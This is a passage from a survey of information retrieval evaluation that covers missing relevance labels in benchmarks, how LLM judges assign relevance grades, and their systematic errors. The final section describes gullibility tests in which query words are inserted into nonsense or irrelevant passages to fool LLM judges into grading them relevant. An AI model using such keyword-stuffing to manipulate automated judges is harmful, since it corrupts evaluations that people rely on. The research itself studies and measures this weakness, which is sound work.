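Some of the drop to 0.157 is probably noise, since 31 queries with one label each contain little information. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) made a larger comparison in *AIR-BENCH*, which introduces an automatically generated benchmark of the same name. To test their method, they had GPT-4 write 7,429 queries from passages in MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection of Bing queries and web passages. They then ranked 17 retrieval models on these queries, with only the source passages labelled, and on 6,980 of the original Bing queries. Based on the published scores, the two rankings disagreed on 30 of 136 pairs of models, or 22%, compared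 with 42% of pairs in the TREC data. The two comparisons also ranked different systems, but more queries seem to help, and a good deal of error seems to remain.

### How often good results count as errors

Benchmarks with human queries have gaps as well. The MS MARCO set that Chen and colleagues used has about 1.07 passages labelled relevant per query, so their "real" ranking also rests on incomplete labels. The problem was known before language models were commonly used as labellers. *DuReader_retrieval* (2022), which presents a Chinese benchmark, pooled the results of several systems and had people look for missed passages. All three models it tested scored higher afterwards.

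Missing labels matter most when systems are already good. In *REAL-MM-RAG*, Wasserman, Pony and colleagues (2025) examined ViDoRe and MMLongBench, two benchmarks in which systems search for images of document pages. From each, they took 50 queries for which a strong model, ColQwen, had ranked first a page that wasn't labelled relevant. Five people then judged whether that page could answer the query. They said it could in 86.9% of judgments on ViDoRe and 77.8% on MMLongBench. Most of ColQwen's apparent mistakes were therefore good results, and a better model could score much higher only by happening to rank the labelled page above an equally good one.

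These percentages are shares of apparent errors, so they are higher than rates based on all results. For example, if a model ranked the labelled page first for 85% of queries, and 87% of its other first choices were good, 13% of all its first choices would be false negatives. *MRMR* (2025), a benchmark of expert-level questions involving text and images, reports rates based on all results. People checked 120 of the best model's top results in each of two groups of tasks and found false negative rates of 2.5% and 3.3%. These rates are low even allowing for the different denominator. One likely reason is that the annotators were told to look for related queries and to label each query's documents for the others too.

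### Filling the gaps with a language model

One remedy is to have a model label the documents that people haven't. Upadhyay, Kamalloo and Lin (2024), in *LLMs Can Patch Up Missing Relevance Judgments in Evaluation*, tested this on three years of TREC's Deep Learning track. They randomly deleted up to 90% of the labels with grades of 1 to 3, then had a model replace them. The prompt defined the four grades and gave two examples of each. With 90% of these labels deleted, the rankings of 36 to 62 runs had the following tau correlations with the original rankings:

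| Year | Gaps count as irrelevant | Vicuna-7B fills gaps | GPT-3.5 Turbo fills gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.624 | 0.862 | 0.927 |
| 2020 | 0.720 | 0.893 | 0.934 |
| 2021 | 0.508 | 0.871 | 0.923 |

Both models are old and weak by current standards, and Vicuna-7B is small enough to run on one graphics card. But the test was easy. None of the missing passages had a grade of 0, so a program that gave them all a 2 would never have been wrong by more than one grade. The deletions were also random, which spreads the gaps over all runs. In practice, gaps are concentrated in the results of new systems, because they didn't contribute to the pool.

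Abbasiantaeb, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Use Large Language Models to Fill Relevance Judgment Holes?*, simulated the arrival of a new system using 28 runs from TREC's 2023 track on conversational assistants. For one run at a time, they deleted the labels of documents that no other run had found and had GPT-3.5 label those documents instead. They then compared the run's rank with its rank under human labels. The rank changed more when GPT-3.5 had labelled more of the run's top ten documents.

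The likely cause is the model's leniency. In a sample of 917 documents, GPT-3.5 gave the top grade to 222, while the assessors gave it to 23. Suppose an old and a new system each return a passage that an assessor would grade 1. An assessor has already graded the old system's passage 1, but the model grades the new system's passage 2. Over many queries, the new system looks better, although the two are equally good. A model that was too strict would make the new system look worse.

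When a Llama model from Meta filled the gaps, runs stayed close to their original ranks, however many gaps they had. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues attribute this to the closer agreement between Llama's labels and the assessors'. For a model like GPT-3.5, they advise relabelling the whole pool, so that its leniency affects every system. When GPT-3.5 labelled everything, the ranking by nDCG over full result lists correlated with the official one at a tau of up to 0.93. Relabelling everything means setting aside the existing human labels, though. If a model's grades match people's on average, filling only the gaps is probably safe and keeps the human labels, which are better.

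Leniency is a particular problem for R@10, the share of all relevant documents that reach the top ten, because every document a model wrongly labels relevant adds to the total a system is supposed to find. *NormasTCU* found LLM labels inadequate for R@10 and P@10 but usable for MRR, which depends only on the rank of the first relevant document.

### Relabelling suspected false negatives

Labelling every gap is impossible in a large collection, so some builders check only the likeliest documents. The AIR-Bench procedure works in three steps:

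1. An embedding model called bge-m3 fetches 1,000 documents for each query.
2. Three rerankers, which are slower models that read the query and a document together, each reorder the 1,000.
3. GPT-4 judges any document that at least two rerankers place in their top ten, and the ones it finds relevant get a label.

GPT-4 also rejects queries that the source passage doesn't answer, and it writes decoy documents that resemble the passage but are meant not to answer the query. The procedure deletes any decoy that turns out to be relevant.

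On the MS MARCO test, this removed 1,110 queries and raised the number of relevance labels from 7,429 to 31,447, or about five per remaining query. The ranking moved closer to the one on the original queries. Spearman's correlation, another measure of agreement between rankings, where 1 means the same order, rose from 0.69 to 0.82. The number of pairs that the two rankings order differently fell from 30 to 24, a smaller improvement than the correlation suggests. Because the procedure removes bad queries and adds labels at the same time, the test can't show how much each change contributed.

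The procedure also limits how many documents GPT-4 can label. A document must appear in the top ten of at least two of the three rerankers, so GPT-4 sees at most 15 documents from the original collection for any query. If a query had 40 relevant passages, most would remain unlabelled. A relevant document also goes unlabelled if bge-m3 doesn't retrieve it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the retrieval models used for checking may bias the benchmark. In their test, though, bge-m3 didn't benefit from the corrections. It ranked 14th on the original queries, third on the synthetic ones before the corrections and sixth after them.

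Evidence about whether models can recognise false negatives comes mostly from training data. Retrieval models learn from queries paired with relevant passages and with "hard negatives", which look similar but supposedly don't answer the query. *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance* (Thakur, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o mini to screen the hard negatives in seven datasets, and GPT-4o, which cost about eight times as much, to recheck the flagged queries. In MS MARCO, GPT-4o mini found at least one false negative for 391,965 of 485,823 training queries, and GPT-4o confirmed 326,301 of these, or 67% of all the training queries. (The paper's text gives 56%, which doesn't match its counts.) In HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require two documents, GPT-4o rejected more than half of what GPT-4o mini had flagged. A single cheap model may therefore do well on one collection and badly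 on another.

Thakur and colleagues then trained an embedding model on each version of the data and tested it on BEIR, a set of benchmarks with human labels. The average nDCG@10 was 0.508 with the original data, 0.511 after deleting the suspected false negatives and 0.515 after relabelling them as relevant. Deleting every training example that contained a suspected false negative lowered the average to 0.506. The differences are small, but they suggest that enough of the new labels were correct to be useful.

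Many individual labels were still doubtful. People checked 670 of the hard negatives, and their labels agreed with GPT-4o's at a kappa of 0.39 and with GPT-4o mini's at 0.32. *ARHN* (2026) reports similar kappas for newer open models on 500 passages, from 0.31 for the smallest Qwen3 model tested to 0.37 for the largest. Both samples came from queries with at least one suspected false negative, which makes them harder to label than a typical pool.

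In one example from Thakur and colleagues, the question is which of two magazines, *Latin Mass Magazine* or *Saveur*, is about food. GPT-4o accepted an article about a third magazine, *Food & Wine*, which is on the topic but doesn't answer the question. For the query "name meaning yin and yang", the extra passages really were relevant, because it is so general that almost any introduction to the subject answers it. In another case the original label was wrong. The labelled passage gave the founding date of an ice hockey team, but the question was about the league, and the supposed false negative gave the league's date.

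Because models make such mistakes, the number of false negatives they report does not give a benchmark's error rate. *Benchmarking and Enabling Efficient Chinese Medical Retrieval via Asymmetric Encoders* (2026) had GPT-4o grade the top 50 results for each query in two medical benchmarks, and GPT-4o judged many unlabelled documents relevant. This is a good reason to suspect that the benchmarks are missing labels, but people would have to check a sample to estimate how many.

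### Deleting doubtful documents and queries

Deletion avoids having to decide whether a document is relevant. *Position-Aware Heterogeneous Information Retrieval Benchmark* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for PosIR, which tests whether retrieval models overlook answers that come late in a document. Each PosIR query needs exactly one answer in a known place, so additional relevant documents would complicate the measurement.

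As in AIR-Bench, bge-m3 retrieves 1,000 documents per query. Two small rerankers then score them, and any document that either reranker scores above the source document is permanently removed from the collection, along with any queries written from it.

Deleting every document that a reranker scores above the source document removes irrelevant documents that mislead the reranker as well as relevant ones. But the misleading documents are what make a benchmark difficult. Suppose two equally good rerankers, X and Y, each rank an irrelevant document above the source for 20 of 100 queries, and the two sets of queries don't overlap. If a builder deletes every document that X scored above the source, X will rank the source first for all 100 queries. Y will still fail on its 20, so the benchmark will show a gap of 20 percentage points between them.

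Other systems can share this advantage over systems that work differently if they make the same mistakes as X, for example because they learned from the same data or from X's scores. In PosIR's English and Chinese collections, neither filtering reranker can score any of the documents it checked above the source document, so each would get a nearly perfect result if tested on reordering those documents.

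Zeng and colleagues tested ten embedding models and no rerankers, which makes the problem less direct. The model that had fetched the candidates, bge-m3, came last, but it was also last of the ten on the retrieval part of MMTEB, a large general benchmark, so it may still have benefited from the filtering. Comparing all ten models' scores before and after the deletions would show whether the models related to the filters gained more than the rest.

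Deletion also leaves some false negatives behind, because a relevant document that both rerankers score just below the source document stays in the collection and counts as irrelevant. Thakur and colleagues tested six rerankers, and the best found only 52.5% of the suspected false negatives that GPT-4o flagged in a financial dataset and 63.8% in HotpotQA. Zeng and colleagues reviewed 500 English queries with their source documents and answers. Such a review can find bad queries or wrong answers, but not relevant documents elsewhere in the collection.

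Wasserman and colleagues built their own benchmark without retrieval models. They used Pixtral-12B, a model that reads images, to check each query against every page, and kept only queries that a single page answered. With about 5,000 final queries and 8,000 pages, this takes up to 40 million checks. The TREC 2023 collection has 138 million passages, so a single query there would take 138 million checks. The search still missed some pages. When people examined 50 of ColQwen's apparent errors on the finished benchmark, they judged the page it had retrieved to be a good answer 31.9% of the time. Keeping only queries with one answering page also removes the broad queries that are common in real searches.

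Human labelling also misses relevant passages when retrieval models choose what people see. For *STCALIR* (Hatem, Mammasse and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Algerian legal texts, BM25 and six embedding models fetched passages for 100 queries written by people. Five rerankers then picked the ten best passages per query, and experts labelled only those, finding 434 relevant passages among 1,000. This reduced the labelling work by about 99%. However, the researchers expect the first stage to find only about 80% of the relevant passages, and keeping only ten per query loses more. A new retrieval model will lose points for returning the missing passages, which models similar to those used for selection will rarely do.

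## How a language model assigns relevance labels

An LLM judge labels a pool one document at a time. For each document, a program sends the model a prompt and reads a grade from the reply. Rewording the prompt's instructions without changing their meaning can alter agreement with human assessors about as much as switching to another good model.

### From Bing's labeller to UMBRELA

Faggioli and colleagues (2023) were among the first academics to test whether a language model could assign relevance labels. They prompted GPT-3.5 to act as a TREC assessor and decide whether a document was relevant. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (Arabzadeh and Clarke, 2025) summarises their results: kappa with human labels ranged from 0.07 to 0.49, but on TREC's 2021 Deep Learning track, the model's labels ranked systems in much the same order as human labels did (tau of 0.86).

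*Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) reports that Bing had used LLM labels, together with those of expert labellers, for most of its offline testing since late 2022. Bing's team had collected ratings from people who judged results for their own searches, which gave about 2.5 million pairs of a better and a worse result. The team picked the model and prompt that agreed best with these searchers. GPT-4 was 28% more accurate than typical crowd workers at a twentieth of the cost, while Microsoft's own employees were 24% more accurate at eight times the cost. Because accuracy was measured against the searchers' own ratings, a model could score higher than third-party human labellers, which is impossible when third-party labels are the standard.

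Bing still checks the model's labels. Every week, trained assessors relabel a sample, and the model relabels a fixed set of queries so that the team can spot sudden changes. Large shifts in disagreement between the model and the assessors are rare, and when the team investigates them, it finds that the model is right about as often as the assessors.

Microsoft released no software, and the prompt behind the Bing figures is private. Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) therefore rebuilt the labeller as an open tool, *UMBRELA*, using GPT-4o and a prompt that Thomas and colleagues had tested on public TREC data. The name stands for "UMbrela is the Bing RELevance Assessor".

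### One passage through the prompt

*Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (Farzi and Dietz, 2025) shows what four other models returned for the same passage. The query, from TREC's 2020 Deep Learning track, is "what are best foods to lower cholesterol". The passage explains that soluble fiber lowers cholesterol and lists foods that contain it, including oat bran, nuts, beans and lentils. It then covers insoluble fiber, found in wheat bran and whole grains. The human assessor gave the passage a 2.

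UMBRELA's prompt starts with four grades much like those of the 2024 RAG track. A 2 is for an answer that may be unclear or buried, and a 3 is for a passage that is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer. A second paragraph restates the grades, not quite consistently, since a 3 now requires that the passage "only and entirely refers to the topic". The query and passage come next, followed by these steps:

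1. Consider the intent behind the search.
2. Measure how well the content matches a likely intent (M).
3. Measure how trustworthy the passage is (T).
4. Weigh these aspects and decide on a final score (O).

The last line asks for the score in a fixed format, without any reasoning.

Someone following these steps would probably conclude that the searcher wants a list of foods and that the passage contains one, mixed with other material. That fits a 2, although Farzi and Dietz think a 3 would also be defensible. DeepSeek V3 returned only a final score of 2. Llama 3.3 70B gave a 2 for M, T and O. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, wrote a short introduction, then gave a 3 for trustworthiness (T) and a 2 overall (O). FLAN-T5-large, a Google model with under a billion parameters, returned only a 3.

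A program has to extract one grade from each of these replies. Farzi and Dietz's parser looks for the requested format, then for a score marked O, then for any number standing alone. If it finds nothing, it records a 0, so a formatting error becomes a label of "irrelevant". This happened with 1.6% to 1.9% of Llama 3 8B's replies. Thomas and colleagues instead dropped the replies they couldn't parse, 90 out of 96,000. Dropping them makes the missing labels easy to find and fill in, which is better than recording false 0s that look like any other label.

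DeepSeek's reply also shows a weakness of the prompt. A language model writes its reply in order, so the final score can draw on the M and T scores if the model writes those first. But when the model writes only the final score, nobody can tell whether it followed the steps.

The trustworthiness step adds another difficulty, because the scale used by NIST's assessors doesn't mention trust. The model could give a passage with a correct answer a lower grade because its tone is dubious.

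On five years of data from the TREC Deep Learning track, GPT-4o gave the same grade as the human assessors for roughly 75% of the passages they graded 0, 50% of the 1s, 30% of the 2s and 45% of the 3s. It agreed with them least often on grade 2, which covers passages that contain an answer but also other material.

### Wording, reasoning and choice of model

Thomas and colleagues tested 32 versions of their prompt by switching five features on and off. They ran these on a sample of 3,000 labelled documents from TREC's 2004 Robust track, whose topics have a full description and narrative. When labels were reduced to relevant or not relevant, kappa between the model's labels and TREC's ranged from 0.20 to 0.64 across the prompts.

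| Feature added to the prompt | Average change in kappa |
|---|---|
| "You are a search quality rater" | −0.04 |
| Description of the information need | +0.01 |
| Narrative with relevance criteria | +0.06 |
| Separate scores for topic match and trust | +0.21 |
| Five simulated judges | −0.13 |

Asking for separate scores helped most. The model had to score the page's match to the query's intent (M) and its trustworthiness (T) before giving an overall score (O). Thomas and colleagues suspect that working in steps matters more than which aspects the model scores. UMBRELA's prompt lists the same steps, but DeepSeek's reply shows that a model can skip writing them down, so UMBRELA may get less of the benefit. The simulated judges were meant to reduce noise through averaging, but the model wrote all five opinions in one reply, so later opinions could copy earlier ones.

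The best prompt included the description, the narrative and the aspects, and became known as DNA. UMBRELA keeps that name, but its prompt takes only a query and a passage as input, so it has no written description or narrative of the information need.

Thomas and colleagues then paraphrased their best prompt 42 times. Kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72, and they couldn't see why some wordings worked better. A casual version beginning "Rate each web page for how well it matches the query" scored 0.72, compared with 0.64 for the careful original. The improvement carried over to other documents. In 989 of 1,000 trials, the paraphrase that scored best on a random half of the documents beat the original on the other half. Anyone with a few hundred trustworthy labels can therefore gain something by trying several wordings, but a single published kappa is a poor guide to how a slightly different prompt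 would perform.

It is less clear whether asking for an explanation helps. UMBRELA's software includes a "basic" prompt that asks for an explanation before the grade. Farzi and Dietz compared it with the standard prompt using Llama 3 8B. With the basic prompt, kappa on the four grades was the same for 2019 (0.108), slightly higher for 2020 (0.126 against 0.115) and slightly lower for 2023 (0.173 against 0.187). The basic prompt also leaves out intent and trustworthiness, so it would have been hard to attribute even a clear difference to the explanation.

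The choice of model made a larger difference. On the 2019 data, kappa was 0.36 for both GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, 0.27 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.11 for Llama 3 8B and 0.05 for FLAN-T5-large. System rankings were affected much less, with a tau of 0.86 to 0.90 for all five models, although tau for FLAN-T5-large fell to 0.72 on the 2020 data. A small model may be good enough to rank systems of very different quality, but its individual labels are poorly suited to training or finding errors.

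Keller and colleagues ran the DNA prompt on the same Robust documents with 11 more recent open models. Nine matched or exceeded the original kappa of 0.64, and the best reached 0.80. The Robust labels have been public for about two decades, so the models' training data may have included them, which could have raised agreement. The best model depends on the collection. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B agreed with the assessors more than OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did on Robust, but less on the two Deep Learning collections.

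### Writing out the information need

Modern test collections often have no narrative, so Keller and colleagues had a model write a title, a description and a narrative from each query. A judge then used these to label the documents. In another version, the model also saw one document that people had labelled relevant and one they had labelled irrelevant. The table shows gpt-oss-120b's agreement with human labels, measured by kappa on the full grading scale.

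| What the judge received | Robust 2004 | Deep Learning 2019 | Deep Learning 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original topic | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Topic written from the query | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Topic written from the query and two labelled documents | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

The original topics are full human-written ones for Robust and bare queries for the Deep Learning tracks. On Robust, none of the topics written for gpt-oss-120b came close to the human ones. On the Deep Learning data, adding a topic written from the query alone didn't improve kappa reliably, probably because the model still had to guess what the searcher meant. Adding two labelled examples did improve it reliably, since they give evidence of how the assessor separated relevant from non-relevant documents. Using more than two or three examples of each kind added little.

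Even a guess can be useful, though, because it makes a judge stricter. gpt-oss-120b gave the top grade to 16% of passages when it saw only the 2019 queries, and to 3% when it saw topics written from those queries. The human assessors had given it to 7.5%. With the topics, the model's average distance from the human grade fell from 0.67 to 0.58, although exact agreement, corrected for chance, was lower. Across the four models that Keller and colleagues tested, full topics cut the share of 2019 passages graded above 0 from 71% to 60%, compared with 44% for the human assessors.

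Using the same model to write the topic and judge the documents produced only a negligible penalty or bonus on all three collections, so a benchmark builder doesn't need a second model for this step.

### Several criteria instead of one grade

A reader can't tell from a single grade why the model gave it to a passage. *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (Farzi and Dietz, 2025) splits the decision into five prompts. In each of the first four, the model scores the passage from 0 to 3 on one criterion: exactness (how precisely the passage answers the query), coverage (how much of it is about the query), topicality (whether it is about the whole subject) or contextual fit (whether it gives useful background). The fifth prompt contains the query, the passage and the four scores, and the model returns the final grade.

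One query is whether larger lobsters become tougher when cooked. The model gave a passage about how overcooked lobster tails turn chewy a 1 for exactness, a 2 for every other criterion, and a final grade of 2. It gave another passage, in which a chef recommends the knuckle meat over the tail, a 2 for topicality, a 1 for every other criterion, and a final grade of 1. Both final grades match the human ones. Neither passage deals with the size of the lobster, which is apparent from the criterion grades but not from the final grades. Under the definitions, a passage with no answer should get at most a 1, so the model and the assessor may both have graded the first passage too high.

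The fifth prompt weakens this advantage because the model may not base its final grade on the four scores. Farzi and Dietz also tested adding up the scores, a calculation anyone can check. A total of 5 or 6 becomes grade 1, 7 to 9 becomes grade 2, and 10 or more becomes grade 3. The lobster passages total 7 and 5, so they get the same grades as before. Grades from this method ranked systems about as well as those from the fifth prompt.

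Because of its extra prompts, the method took more than five times as long as UMBRELA with Llama 3 8B. It helped most with weak models, raising FLAN-T5-large's tau on the 2020 data from 0.72 to 0.87. The choice of criteria seems less important, since no subset of the four was consistently better or worse than the full set.

A related approach scores a document based on how many nuggets it covers. A nugget is a single fact that a good answer should state or a question it should answer. A model can write the nuggets from the query alone or extract them from documents already judged relevant. Extracting them bases the nuggets on what the collection contains, but it requires existing relevance labels and may favor documents similar to the ones the nuggets came from.

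### Comparing documents in pairs

People often find it easier to choose the better of two documents than to grade each one, and this seems to be true of models too. Arabzadeh and Clarke had GPT-4o compare pairs of documents, showing it each pair twice and reversing their order the second time. If the model chose a different document the second time, the pair counted as a tie. A document's score was the number of comparisons it won.

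The pairwise method was tested against graded, binary and nugget-based labels on three years of Deep Learning data and a set of questions from Yahoo Answers. When people had given one document the best grade for its query and another a 0, the pairwise scores put them in the right order 91% of the time, compared with 79% for UMBRELA. Part of this gap comes from ties, which counted as failures. UMBRELA often gives two documents the same grade because it has only four, while the pairwise score is a count of wins and can take more values.

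Better ordering of documents didn't produce better rankings of systems. The table shows Kendall's tau between each ranking of systems and the official ranking by nDCG@10. Because some methods don't produce grades, Arabzadeh and Clarke scored systems with compatibility, a measure that uses only the order of documents. The top row shows how closely compatibility follows nDCG when the labels are human.

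| Labels | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.953 | 0.956 | 0.916 |
| UMBRELA | 0.920 | 0.894 | 0.890 |
| Binary | 0.869 | 0.922 | 0.904 |
| Pairs | 0.911 | 0.852 | 0.816 |
| Nuggets, all weighted equally | 0.863 | 0.866 | 0.769 |

The comparison may favor UMBRELA, since the official ranking comes from grades on the same scale. Still, these results give little reason to rank systems with pairwise comparisons, which require up to seven comparisons per document, each asked twice, while UMBRELA needs one prompt. Pairwise comparisons look more useful for checking grades, and Arabzadeh and Clarke suggest that people could review the UMBRELA grades they contradict.

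### Summaries and the cost of a label

The cost of a label depends mainly on how much text the model reads. In *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments*, Mohtadi, Roitero and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o with UMBRELA's prompt to label 20,277 query-passage pairs from TREC's 2024 RAG track. This cost $35.10, or about 0.17 cents per label. At that rate, labeling all of the roughly 108,000 passages in the track's pools would cost less than $200.

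They then replaced each passage with a summary of at most 80 tokens (words or parts of words), also written by GPT-4o. The cost fell to $22.50, or 0.11 cents per label, and weighted kappa with the human labels stayed at 0.493. But for Llama 3.1 8B, kappa for relevant versus irrelevant dropped from 0.38 with full passages to 0.10 with the short summaries.

The figures exclude the cost of writing the summaries, so the real saving is smaller. Passages in this collection average 363 tokens, and UMBRELA's instructions add about 300 more, which stay the same length when a summary replaces the passage. The replacement saves fewer than 300 tokens, but GPT-4o has to process all 363 to write the summary. Summaries therefore save money only if a cheaper model writes them or if they are reused across several judges or queries. They make more sense for long documents than for short passages.

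### Ensembles, trained judges and the LLMJudge challenge

The 2024 LLMJudge challenge tested many of these designs on the same data. Research groups submitted 42 sets of labels for about 4,400 query-passage pairs, drawn from 25 queries in TREC's 2023 Deep Learning track. According to Arabzadeh and Clarke, no group's kappa with the human labels exceeded 0.45, and nearly all were below 0.4.

The submissions' system rankings were close to the human ranking and to each other. Among the 15 best submissions listed in *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments*, tau ranged from 0.909 to 0.952. The highest tau came from a model that had been fine-tuned, or trained further on examples of the task. Farzi and Dietz's four-criteria method came second at 0.948, using the small Llama 3 8B with no extra training. With about 30 systems in the ranking, the difference between the two scores is equivalent to about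 one pair of systems in a different order. The challenge therefore can't show that fine-tuning is better than prompting, or that any of the leading designs is better than the rest. It does show that a method can rank systems well even when many of its labels differ from the human ones, since only 39% of the four-criteria method's labels matched the human grade exactly.

Farzi and Dietz note that ensembles of large models have done marginally better than single ones. The benefit depends on whether the models make different mistakes. If three models each mislabel 20% of documents and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong about 10% of the time, but if they all fail on the same documents, it is still wrong 20% of the time. Keller and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Fröbe and colleagues that LLM judges agree with one another more than with people, which suggests that they share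 many of their errors. Models from different companies are probably better than three prompts for one model, but they too may have learned from similar text.

A reranker can also judge relevance, and it usually costs less to run than a large language model. However, it outputs a score without using written grade definitions, so someone has to choose the cutoffs between grades, preferably with human labels. Thakur and colleagues found that rerankers also miss many of the suspected false negatives that GPT-4o flags. And if a system under test includes the same reranker, the labels used to grade that system come from its own scores.

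### What to record

Labels are reproducible only if another team can send the same text to the same model and interpret the reply in the same way. Reporting "GPT-4o with UMBRELA" is not enough, because UMBRELA's prompt has more than one version. The prompt in the 2024 RAG track study by Upadhyay and colleagues differs from the one released in June 2024. It omits the paragraph that restates the grades, and it requires only part of an exact answer for a grade of 3, where the June prompt required the full exact answer. The labels should therefore be accompanied by the full prompt and any narrative or summary that a model wrote for it.

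The model's exact version and the dates of use matter just as much. Thomas and colleagues used an in-house GPT-4 that outsiders can't run. Keller and colleagues list that model as GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025, two years after the Thomas study appeared. Using an open-weight model avoids the risk that a provider will change or withdraw it, but the record should then include any compression of the weights. Keller and colleagues, for example, ran one Qwen model at reduced precision.

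The generation settings can change labels too. UMBRELA sets the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0, so the model picks the most likely token each time. It also keeps Bing's frequency penalty of 0.5, which makes the model less likely to repeat tokens. In a reply that starts with a 2 for M and a 2 for T, the penalty makes a third 2 less likely, which could change the label in a close case. Newer models also have a setting, separate from the prompt, for how much they reason before answering. Keller and colleagues ran the gpt-oss models at medium effort and the Qwen models with reasoning switched off.

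Finally, the record should include the parser, how it handles unreadable replies, and the cutoff for "relevant". Mohtadi and colleagues count grades of 1 and above as relevant, while UMBRELA's developers count only 2 and 3, so their binary kappas measure different things. Saving the raw replies takes little effort and lets others correct a parsing error or apply another cutoff without running the model again.

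## Systematic errors in LLM relevance labels

Some of the mistakes LLM judges make are systematic. Studies of these mistakes usually count any disagreement with a human assessor as the model's error, although assessors make mistakes too.

### Leniency

The error researchers report most often is leniency. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li et al., 2026) measured it in four small open models: Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. The study used passages from TREC's 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks, with variants of UMBRELA's prompt. Depending on the model and the year, 45% to 67% of grades were higher than the assessor's, and 5% to 12% were lower. On average, grades were 0.5 to 0.9 points too high on the 0 to 3 scale. Most errors were mild. The models often gave irrelevant passages a 1 or a 2, but rarely a 3.

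One likely cause is that a model grades each passage without having seen any others. Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Use of LLMs for Relevance Labelling* that an assessor who comes across an excellent passage may judge later ones more strictly. The model has nothing to compare a passage with, and almost every passage in a pool has something to do with the query.

When asked for a plain yes or no, the four models still wrongly accepted 19% to 45% of all passages. These rates are lower than those for four grades, but they aren't directly comparable because a two-point scale leaves fewer ways to rate a passage too high. When Yu and colleagues reduced the four grades to relevant and not relevant, the graded prompt produced fewer false positives than the yes-or-no prompt.

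The models' confidence does not help identify the errors. Confidence here is the probability a model assigns to the grade it chooses. On the 2019 data, Gemma's average confidence was 0.989 for passages it wrongly labeled relevant and 0.987 for those it correctly labeled relevant. The gap was at most 0.04 for any of the four models.

These four models are weak judges, so their error rates are little evidence of how often larger models err. On the 2019 data, their agreement with the assessors across four grades was a kappa of 0.11 to 0.22, well below the 0.36 that Farzi and Dietz found for GPT-4o.

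Alaofi and colleagues tested nine models from 2023 and 2024, some of them much larger, on 4,222 passages from the 2021 and 2022 tracks. NIST's assessors had graded 33% of these passages 2 or 3, which counts as relevant. For five of the models, the table shows the share of passages labelled relevant with each of three prompts. The basic prompt asks only for a grade, and the second also asks for an explanation. The third, adapted from the DNA prompt, asks how useful the passage would be for writing a report.

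| Model | Basic | With explanation | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 38% | 41% |
| GPT-4 | 53% | 31% | 57% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 61% | 50% | 71% |
| Llama 3 70B | 63% | 59% | 67% |
| Command R+ | 84% | 70% | 78% |

GPT-4o's labels were fairly close to the assessors' with every prompt, while GPT-4's were close only when it had to explain its grade. Every model except GPT-4o labeled the smallest share of passages relevant with the explanation prompt, so asking for an explanation may reduce leniency, although the prompts also differ in other ways. In the table, "not relevant" labels were correct 82% to 98% of the time, compared with only 39% to 69% for "relevant" labels. When time to check a lenient judge is limited, it makes sense to start with the passages it labeled relevant.

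Lenient LLM labels don't necessarily favour one kind of search system. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) found that five LLMs seemed to apply a lower threshold for relevance than people did, but applied it to all systems alike.

Other judges are too strict. In *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), Faggioli and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 agreed with TREC assessors on 90% of the irrelevant documents in one collection but on only half of the relevant ones. With one prompt, the GPT-4 judge of Thomas and colleagues labeled 44% of documents irrelevant, while the assessors labeled 33% irrelevant. In *LLMs as Assessors* (2026), Saha, Mitra and Dutta found errors in both directions on a collection of Wikipedia articles from 2009. Llama 3.1 8B labeled 90% of the relevant articles as relevant, but also 70% of the irrelevant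 ones that search systems had ranked highly. GPT-4.1 mini labeled only 61% of the relevant articles and 22% of the irrelevant ones as relevant.

Thomas et al. and Saha et al. gave their judges long documents and a full narrative, while most findings of leniency come from short passages and bare queries. A narrative states what doesn't count as relevant, which gives the judge reasons to reject a document. The type of model probably also matters. *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026) used o3, a 2025 reasoning model from OpenAI, to judge whether images and text matched. In one test, 83% of the pairs o3 accepted were correct, but it missed a third of those an expert accepted. Benchmark builders therefore can't assume that a new judge will be lenient, and correcting for leniency without measuring it could make the labels worse.

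### Passage length and style

Yu and colleagues also tested whether a passage's form affects its grade. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite passages in the active voice, in the passive voice, as a summary and as a longer version, and compared the judges' grades for the originals and the rewrites. The active and passive versions had nearly identical effects. Summaries got lower grades than the originals. Longer versions raised the grades of passages that had started low, but sometimes lowered the grades of passages that had started high.

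The result for longer versions may be partly noise. The researchers chose passages by the judge's first grade, and a grade of 0 can only rise while a 3 can only fall, so any rewrite that made grades slightly more random would produce this pattern. The lower grades for summaries are harder to explain as noise, but a summary may leave out a detail that answers the query. Gemini checked its own rewrites for changes in meaning, so such losses could have gone unnoticed. Still, anyone who shortens documents to save money should test whether the judge becomes stricter.

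### Attraction to query words

Alaofi and colleagues read the passages that models had wrongly accepted and noticed that many contained the query's words without answering it. With the basic prompt, the passages GPT-4o wrongly accepted contained 81% of the query's words on average, compared with 71% for those it rightly rejected. The difference was significant for all nine models.

A correlation like this can't show that the words caused the error, so the researchers inserted the words themselves. These gullibility tests, which the group introduced in a 2024 conference paper, *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, used two kinds of passage:

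- **Random passages:** 100 words drawn at random from a collection of English texts, which make no sense together. There was one for each of the 53 queries from 2021.
- **Irrelevant passages:** real search results that both NIST and the model under test had rejected. There were up to 50 for each combination of model and prompt.

They inserted the query into each passage, either whole at a random point or as individual words scattered through the text. Neither change adds any information, so the correct grade is still 0.

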